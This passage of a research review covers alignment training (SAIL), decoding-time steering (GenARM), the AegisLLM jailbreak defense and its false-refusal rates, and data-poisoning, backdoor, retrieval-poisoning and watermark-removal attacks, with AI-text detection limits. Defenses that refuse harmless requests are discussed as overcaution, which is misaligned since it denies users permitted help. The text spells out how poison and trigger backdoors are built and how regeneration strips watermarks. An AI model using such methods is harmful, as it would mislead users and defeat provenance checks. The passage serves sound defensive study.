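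Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, already relied on this substitution, but it learns from a fixed set of responses. SAIL applies the substitution to the two-level problem, which reduces it to a single-level one, and draws some responses from the model as it trains. An extra term in the update accounts for the model's influence on which responses appear.

The new responses still need to be rated, and Ding and colleagues tried three arrangements. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one marked as preferred in the dataset. The team measured the added training time on a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters.

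| Method | Source of responses and ratings | Added training time | Win rate, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | Win rate, Llama-3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed responses and ratings | None | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| SAIL-DDP | The model re-rates some fixed responses | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| SAIL-DPP | The model writes and rates some new responses | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| SAIL-DPR | The model writes some new responses and a separate reward model rates them | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% |

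The model that rated its own new responses had the highest win rates, which is surprising because it had no outside judge. In tests on the smaller model, however, training became unstable when the share of self-generated data went above 0.3. The abstract's description of the added computation as minimal is true only of SAIL-DDP, which gave Llama-3 a lower win rate than DPO did. Because the main comparison is with DPO, it does not show how much of the gain comes from fresh responses alone. Simpler methods that repeatedly collect new responses would share that part of the gain.

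In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a team outside the group, later identified a mathematical limitation of SAIL. Its training moves uphill in small steps, so it is guaranteed to find the best settings only if the objective has a single peak. The team could prove that SAIL's objective has this shape only near the starting point, where β times the distance moved is below about 0.174. They added a second penalty for drifting from a reference model, which extended the guarantee to the whole region the algorithm searches. Their version also outperformed plain SAIL on simulated robots and language models. The proof applies to a simplified model, roughly equivalent to training only the last layer of a network.

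### Steering a model as it writes

A better training method still produces one model with one balance of preferences, but users want different balances. Covering the range from pure helpfulness to pure harmlessness in steps of 10% would require training 11 models. Huang (2025) also said in an April talk, *Alignment on the Fly*, that she would like to use a model with 400 billion parameters but could only afford to train one with about 7 billion.

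The formula for the best balance lets developers avoid this by leaving the base model unchanged and applying the reward while the model generates text. However, an ordinary reward model scores complete responses, while a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some earlier methods scored the unfinished text using reward models trained only on finished responses.

At each position, *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) takes ten candidate tokens, generates a continuation for each, and scores the resulting responses with the reward model. Candidates that lead to better responses become more likely. An earlier method generated its continuations with the unaligned base model, which can give a good token a low score because the rest of the response is poor. *Transfer Q* uses an already aligned model, and if that model was trained on a different reward,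 the method reweights its continuations to compensate.

GPT-4 judged Transfer Q's answers at least as good as a DPO model's on 70% to 77% of prompts, depending on the setup. The DPO model also supplied the continuations in these tests, so Transfer Q improved on training-time alignment but did not replace it.

The method is slow because it writes so much text that it then throws away. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, removed the need to look ahead by building a reward model that works like a language model and gives every possible next token a probability. The reward for a whole response is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. Training uses the same human comparisons as before and takes only about 4% longer than for an ordinary reward model. During generation,

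new token probability ∝ base probability × (reward model's probability)^(1/β)

Suppose the base model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. At β = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.27 and 0.73, so the second token becomes the more likely one. At β = 2, the reward model's probabilities are replaced by their square roots, which gives about 0.43 and 0.57, so the second token still leads but by a smaller margin.

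Xu and colleagues proved that any reward function is equivalent to one of this form, the logarithm of a probability, because the two differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. But the proof concerns whole responses, whereas GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token. This can give different results from rescaling the probabilities of whole responses, so GenARM approximates the ideal distribution.

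GenARM worked about as well as training the model with DPO. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated GenARM's response higher 48% of the time and DPO's higher 45% of the time. GenARM also beat Transfer Q on 66% of prompts and lost on 28%.

Huang said in the talk that GenARM reduced the time to write 500 tokens from 14 hours to 20 seconds, a factor of about 2,500. The difference in the paper is much smaller. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens and Transfer Q took 130.5, a factor of 18, mainly because the timed version of Transfer Q stopped each continuation after 20 tokens. Writing all ten continuations to the end at each of 500 positions would require about 1.25 million tokens, which would take 14 hours at 0.04 seconds per token. The factor of 2,500 is therefore plausible for the full method without parallel processing, but it overstates the speedup over the version the team ran.

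A small reward model can also guide a much larger language model. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter base model, and compared the result with the same base model after DPO training. GenARM recovered more than 70% of the performance gap between the base model and the DPO version when evaluators compared answers with those of a small model from the same family. When they compared answers with GPT-4's, it recovered 50% to just over 60%, depending on whether they corrected for answer length.

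The project page for *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) advertises "90% of fine-tuned performance", which may be a different measure from the share of the gap recovered between the base and trained models. If the base model scored 60 and the trained model 90, recovering 70% of the gap would give a score of 81, which is 90% of the trained model's score.

For conflicting preferences, GenARM uses one reward model per preference and lets the user set the weights. In the earlier example, the 0.2 and 0.8 could come from a harmlessness model, and an added helpfulness model could give the same tokens 0.7 and 0.3. At β = 1, the first token would have a probability of 0.78 with helpfulness alone, 0.53 with a weight of one half on each, and 0.27 with harmlessness alone. Xu and colleagues tested a request for tweets that appear to come from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness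 explained how to make them, one trained only for harmlessness refused, and GenARM with equal weights advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

Each extra preference adds a reward model that must run at every token. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up whose authors include GenARM's first author, criticized this extra computation and the practice of training the reward models independently. It replaced them with a single reward model that takes the user's preferences into account. Newer work such as *UniARM* (2026) still builds on GenARM's token-level reward.

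GenARM also depends on the reward model being right. If people's ratings favored confident answers over accurate ones, GenARM would steer every response toward confidence, and corrupted ratings would do similar damage. Because its reward model can represent fewer functions, Huang hopes GenARM will be less prone to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing what people want. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the proof that the restriction loses nothing. The restriction might still help when training data are limited, but the experiments did not test this.

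### AegisLLM and false refusals

GenARM adapts to what users want, but a system should not satisfy users who try to jailbreak it. The group has studied jailbreaks, including in its AutoDAN work. It has also studied defenses that cause models to refuse harmless requests, and its PHTest collection of more than 3,000 harmless prompts measures these false refusals. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) gives the example of asking how to kill a mosquito, and notes that PHTest revealed higher false-refusal rates under many defenses.

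Cai, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *AegisLLM*, tried to block attacks without refusing so much. Their system gives language models four roles:

- The orchestrator reads the request and decides whether it is safe.
- The responder answers requests that seem safe.
- The evaluator checks the request and the answer together, and sends unsafe cases back to the orchestrator.
- The deflector refuses unsafe requests or gives an uninformative answer.

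In the paper's main example, a user asks how to visualize the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The orchestrator lets the request through, and the responder describes a well-known model of how attacks unfold. The evaluator then flags the answer, and the deflector refuses. The second check is useful here because the request looked safer than the answer. Security staff could have good reasons to ask the same question, so the refusal is correct only because the operator made cybersecurity a forbidden topic.

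Each role follows a written prompt, which software can improve automatically. The team gave the software 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples, 20 for training and 80 for checking the results. The software rewrites the instructions, swaps their worked examples, and keeps the versions that classify requests more accurately, without changing the language model's weights.

Cai and colleagues first tested AegisLLM on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. On multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, Llama-3-8B originally scored between 47% and 71%. With AegisLLM it scored between 24% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, because the deflector picks a random option whenever the orchestrator flags a question. The result shows that the orchestrator recognizes dangerous topics, but the knowledge remains in the model, and anyone who gets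 past the checks can reach it. Optimizing the prompts raised the share of dangerous questions that the system flagged from 74% to 98%. The system also flagged about 8% of general-knowledge questions, which helps explain why the score on those fell from 63% to 58%.

The next test used StrongREJECT, a benchmark where lower scores mean greater safety, to measure resistance to jailbreaks, and PHTest to measure false refusals. All the defenses in the table protect Llama-3-8B.

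| Defense | StrongREJECT score | PHTest prompts answered in full | PHTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 85.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 0.039 | 80.2% | 13.9% |
| Circuit Breaker, which retrains the model | 0.022 | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Self-Reminders, which adds safety reminders to prompts | 0.015 | 32.6% | 55.7% |
| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 88.5% | 7.9% |

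AegisLLM halved the jailbreak score with almost no increase in false refusals. Self-Reminders was safer still, but it would refuse 557 out of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 79 for AegisLLM. An operator might reasonably choose Self-Reminders if they worry more about one successful attack than about hundreds of false refusals.

### Do adaptive defenses work better?

The table supports part of Huang's case for adaptive defenses. AegisLLM offers a better balance than most of the fixed defenses, but several of them stop more jailbreaks. The comparison also favors AegisLLM because the team optimized its prompts with 50 examples from each of the two benchmarks. These examples included PHTest prompts labeled "safe", an advantage that ready-made defenses such as Llama Guard did not have.

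AegisLLM's optimization needs labeled examples and takes place before the test, although the paper describes the system as adapting in real time. To see how quickly it could learn, Cai and colleagues tested it on the 15 attacks that worked best against the undefended model. After five examples from each of five attacks, AegisLLM refused 61% of harmful requests across all 15. With examples from all 15 attacks, it refused 73%, and false refusals rose from 8.7% to 10.3%. Learning from a few attacks helped against others, but the system still failed to refuse more than a quarter of the requests after seeing examples of every attack.

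The protection also requires more computation during use, since a harmless request normally needs three model calls (orchestrator, responder and evaluator) instead of the one an unprotected chatbot needs. Fixed defenses such as Circuit Breaker do most of their extra computation during training, which may require less computation overall for a service with many users.

Using several checks also helps less when they miss the same attacks. If the orchestrator and the evaluator each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they always miss the same ones. AegisLLM allows one language model to play every role, which makes shared mistakes more likely. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that about two in five attacks on agent systems either carry over from the underlying model or become stronger in the agent. The group's own web-agent study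 had similarly found that GPT-4o refused less often as an agent than as a chatbot. Using different models for the checks would probably help, though models with similar training may still share weaknesses.

Research from 2026 gives some support to both sides. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) presents HARD, a system that traces the causes of an agent's failures and revises its defenses, and reports better security without a loss of usefulness. But *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that detecting and blocking attacks can still leave a persistent attacker with the advantage, because each refusal helps improve the next attempt.

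Even without that feedback, repeated attempts improve an attacker's chances. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. An adaptive defense can prevent this only if it detects the attack and updates in time. Cai and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, so their results do not show whether AegisLLM could keep up with an attacker who also adapts.

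## Checking training data and generated content

AegisLLM protects a model while people use it, but it can't undo what the model learned from poisoned data during training. Data poisoning can also affect far more people than a jailbreak, because a poisoned model may mislead someone who asks an ordinary question.

### Poisoned examples

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that poisoned image-text pairs can get past a person checking for captions that don't match their pictures. They attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images. To make a model praise junk food, for example, they used photos of nutritious meals with accurate captions about how healthy the food was. They changed the pixels slightly, by at most 8 levels on a scale of 255, so that each photo had nearly the same internal representation as a picture of junk food. The model therefore learned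 to connect the praise with junk food.

The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on 3,500 clean pairs and 50 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 1.4%. In separate tests, the poisoned model mistook Donald Trump for Joe Biden in more than 95% of new photos, and a check-engine light for a low-fuel light in more than 80%. Its scores on two standard benchmarks barely changed, so routine testing would probably miss the attack.

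The evidence is weaker for one of the persuasion attacks because, even without poisoning, LLaVA-1.5 described playing video games as good for physical health for about half of the test images. A high success rate on that task therefore overstates the poison's effect. Poison made with a different model also worked, though less well. The main experiments all used the same 3,500 clean pairs, so they don't show whether poisoning a larger dataset would take the same 50 poisoned pairs or the same proportion, 1.4%, which would be 14,000 pairs in a million. Xu and colleagues did not test defenses designed to detect or remove the poison.

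Attackers can also poison preference data, especially when companies outsource the rating of responses. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) poisoned a dataset of 42,537 comparisons used for DPO. They swapped the labels on some comparisons, so the worse response counted as the preferred one. In the backdoor version, they also added a trigger to the prompt.

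The researchers compared random examples with ones selected to have the most influence. To find the influential ones, they trained a model on clean data and picked the comparisons where it most strongly favored the better response. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for responses from a backdoored Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters after five passes through the data.

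| Share of data poisoned | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data (about 212 comparisons) did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%, which is eight times as much data. This was a favorable case for the attacker. After only two passes, the ratings at 0.5% were almost the same, at 2.09 for selected examples and 1.99 for random ones. On Mistral 7B, another open model, a separate measure of harm nearly tripled between 0.5% and 1%, so 0.5% was not enough for the full effect. The attacker also needs to know the model, because the most influential examples for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models.

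Without a trigger, the attack needed to swap the labels on 25% of the data even with selected examples, and this had about the same effect as swapping a random 50%. Swapping a random half of the labels leaves no information about which responses people preferred, so an attack on that scale would be hard to miss. Dishonest raters who can only choose between responses are therefore much less dangerous than someone who can also edit the prompts.

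Filters that catch poison in image datasets mostly failed here. The best result came from removing the 10% of examples that the model fit most easily, which caught about 60% of the selected poison but little of the random poison. That test poisoned 5% of the data, so selected poison equal to about 2% of the original dataset remained. This is twice the share that had been enough to attack the same model successfully, although the remaining examples may have been less influential. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), research by other groups suggests that larger models are not inherently more resistant to poisoned preference data.

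### Poisoned documents

An attacker can also poison the documents a model uses instead of the model itself. In retrieval-augmented generation, a small network called a retriever turns the question and every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It then picks the documents whose embeddings best match the question's. Adding the right words to an irrelevant document can push it into the results. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) proposed two defenses that work during retrieval, before the language model receives any documents.

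RAGPart cuts each document into fragments and embeds them separately. It averages the embeddings in every combination of a fixed size, searches with each combination, and keeps the documents that appear most often. Suppose a document has five fragments, two of them poisoned, and each combination contains three fragments. Nine of the ten combinations include a poisoned fragment, but the team assumes that averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment enough to make it harmless. Only the three combinations with both poisoned fragments are then dangerous, so the majority vote rejects the document. With three poisoned fragments, seven combinations contain at least two of them, and rejection is no longer guaranteed.

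RAGMask hides one short stretch of a document at a time and measures how much the document's match with the question drops. If the drop is large, it deletes that stretch and ranks the document again.

Both defenses reduced the success of four kinds of attack on two document collections, the larger of which had 2.7 million documents. RAGPart blocked slightly more attacks, while RAGMask interfered less with ordinary searches but needed more computation. An older defense catches poisoned documents that look like gibberish by removing those with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. In the larger collection, clean documents had a perplexity of 143 and some poisoned ones reached 12,021. The team also trained a language model to write fluent poisoned documents. These had a perplexity of 74, so they looked more natural than the clean ones, but RAGPart and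 RAGMask still worked against them.

The tests used randomly chosen, off-topic documents that an attacker had to force into the results. An attacker wouldn't have to force in a page claiming that the capital of France is Berlin, because it is relevant to a question about the capital of France. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their defenses can't stop such a page, since a retriever measures relevance, not truth. Someone spreading false information would probably write pages of this kind.

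### Removing image watermarks

Checking generated content poses a similar problem, because anyone who wants to pass off an AI image as real has a reason to remove its watermark. An, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *WAVES*, built a benchmark to measure how well watermarks survive. Their main tests covered three:

- Stable Signature alters the generator's decoder, the part that produces the final pixels, so that every image carries a mark.
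- Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise from which the generator starts.
- StegaStamp uses a separate network to mark a finished image.

The 26 attacks fall into three classes. Distortions include cropping, blurring and compression. Regeneration attacks use another model to add noise to the image and then rebuild it. Adversarial attacks make small, calculated pixel changes that cause detection errors.

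The team set the detector to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of unmarked images and measured how many marked images it still caught. Even this strict setting would produce 1,000 false alarms a day on a site that receives a million unmarked images daily. They also combined eight measures of image quality into one damage score, because an attack that ruins the picture is of little use. The mildest attacks typically score about 0.1 and the most destructive about 0.9. The table averages each attack's results over all the strengths tested.

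| Attack | Damage | Tree-Ring detected | Stable Signature detected | StegaStamp detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.26–0.28 | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% |
| Rotation | 0.62–0.65 | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| One regeneration | 0.30–0.33 | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% |
| Four regenerations | 0.44–0.48 | 44.3% | 0.0% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial, with the generator's own encoder | 0.23–0.25 | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
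| Adversarial, with a substitute detector | 0.10–0.15 | 49.9% | 99.9% | 100% |

Regeneration removes Stable Signature's mark because it replaces the output of the system's special decoder with that of an ordinary one. Tree-Ring is vulnerable because its detector must first run the image through an encoder, and an attacker with the same encoder can disrupt that step without visibly changing the picture. An and colleagues therefore advised companies against building watermarked generators on public encoders, which OpenAI had done with DALL·E 3.

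StegaStamp did best overall, but the attackers in these tests did not know which watermark they faced. In one track of the NeurIPS 2024 competition "Erasing the Invisible", entrants knew the algorithm but not its settings. In the other, they were given no information about the watermark (*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, 2025). Each track had 300 images, and the scoring combined watermark removal with image quality. The team that finished fifth out of 65 removed the mark from all 150 of its StegaStamp test images, according to its paper, *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025). The team's quality loss was 0.130 on the competition's scale, where lower is better. StegaStamp's high scores in *WAVES* are therefore weak evidence of how well it resists an attacker who prepares for it.

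Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) later reported results for 32 watermarks and 34 attacks in *WARP*, and found no watermark that resisted every attack. They criticize *WAVES* for evaluating only three watermarks, although their own comparison table lists five. Even so, the three in the main results were a narrow sample and gave a misleading picture of regeneration. In *WAVES*, StegaStamp survived regeneration much better than the two watermarks built into the generator. *WARP* found the opposite pattern in its larger set. Marks added to finished images were especially vulnerable to regeneration, while some built-in marks, such as Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, held up much better. Newer attacks may explain part of the difference, since the most destructive ones used FLUX, a more recent image generator.

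Abud and colleagues also tried adding a second watermark on top of the first. Applying the same method twice usually erased the original mark, unless the method used a secret key and the second mark used a different key. Rotation remained a problem for many watermarks that resisted other attacks. StegaStamp was still the most robust of the marks added to finished images, but it was among the more visible.

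### Can anyone detect AI text?

Text is harder to check because much of it has no watermark, so a detector has to rely on differences between human and machine writing. In 2023, a Maryland group that included Huang disagreed with another that included Soheil Feizi, her partner on the DARPA robustness project, about whether such detection can work.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Feizi's group, proved a limit that applies to every detector. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that human and machine writing assign to any set of texts. TV is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector with a false-positive rate of *f* can catch at most a share *f* + TV of machine texts. Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates gives

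AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the detector's ROC curve, is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human text. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. If TV is 0.1, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. At the same TV and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch at most 11% of machine texts.

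The group argued that TV will shrink as models improve, and their estimates did fall as GPT-2 models grew larger. But to make the calculation possible, they had to sort the whole vocabulary into five groups, which hides most differences in wording. They also showed that paraphrasing defeats text watermarks. After several rounds of automatic rewriting, detection of watermarked passages fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Human raters judged that about 70% of the rewritten passages preserved the content well.

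Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues in Huang's group accepted the formula in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), but replied that a detector often has more than one text to examine. For example, a suspected social media bot may have thousands of posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows.

Suppose humans use a certain phrase in 45% of posts and a bot uses it in 55%, with no other difference. TV is 0.1, and it is hard to tell from one post whether a human or the bot wrote it. In 1,000 posts, though, a human would use the phrase in about 450 and the bot in about 550, and these counts would typically vary by only 16. More generally, whenever TV is 0.1 for one text, it is at least 0.993 for 1,000 independent texts, so the ceiling on AUROC rises from 0.595 to more than 0.9999.

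Real posts, however, are not independent. If the 1,000 posts came from ten templates, and every post copied its template's choice about the phrase, the detector would have only ten pieces of evidence, and the ceiling would be about 0.71. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent texts, but the number of samples their formula requires also grows with each group of related texts. Collecting more posts on the same topic may therefore do little to improve detection.

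Their experiments support the general trend. Detectors improved as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. In one test, giving a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the detector's scores followed a bell curve, a second text would raise AUROC to only about 0.81. The paired detector also trained on differently arranged data, which may explain some of the extra gain.

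Huang's group has the better argument for accounts with many varied posts, but that argument helps much less with a student's essay. A 40-sentence essay would offer 40 chances to use the phrase in the earlier example. Even if the sentences were independent, a detector that wrongly flagged about 1% of honest students' essays would catch only about 13% of AI-written ones. The argument also assumes that every text has the same source, but many people write some things themselves and use AI for others. Both groups tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their experiments don't measure TV for current models.

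### Watermarks and copyright

A text watermark adds an artificial difference between human and machine text, so a detector doesn't have to rely on natural ones. A common method divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and makes the model favor green words, which a detector then counts. *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation* (Panaitescu-Liess, Che, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines two side effects of watermarking, one helpful to copyright owners and one harmful.

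Watermarking helps by making a model less likely to repeat its training text word for word. A memorized passage contains many red words, and the watermark makes each of them less likely. The team used a strength of δ = 10, which multiplies the odds of a green word over a red one by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. With one watermark, perplexity rose to 5.1 times its original value even for the passage that Llama-30B was most likely to reproduce. Over 32 words, this makes an exact copy about 5.1³², or more than 10²², times less likely.

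That number overstates the protection, because changing one word also prevents an exact copy, and the result could still infringe copyright. In a more relevant experiment with near copies, a strong watermark did make the output of heavily memorized books less similar to the original. The effect doesn't depend on a detectable signal, since random changes of the same strength raised the perplexity of Llama-30B's easiest passage almost as much, to 5.0 times its original value. The protection comes from disturbing the model's word choices, and a disturbance this strong also lowers the quality of its writing.

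The harmful effect is on membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. These tests look for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability, and a watermark distorts those probabilities. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that watermarking lowered the tests' AUROC by as much as 16.4 percentage points, though many drops were below 5. The tests were not very accurate even without a watermark. Four of them scored between about 59% and 78% on one set of Wikipedia passages.

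The team corrected for the watermark by dividing the probability of each green word by *e*^δ, which recovered some of the loss. The correction improved one test in 95% of cases, by up to 4.8 points. But it requires the word lists, the watermark's strength and the model's probability for every word. A copyright owner would normally have to get these from the company under investigation.
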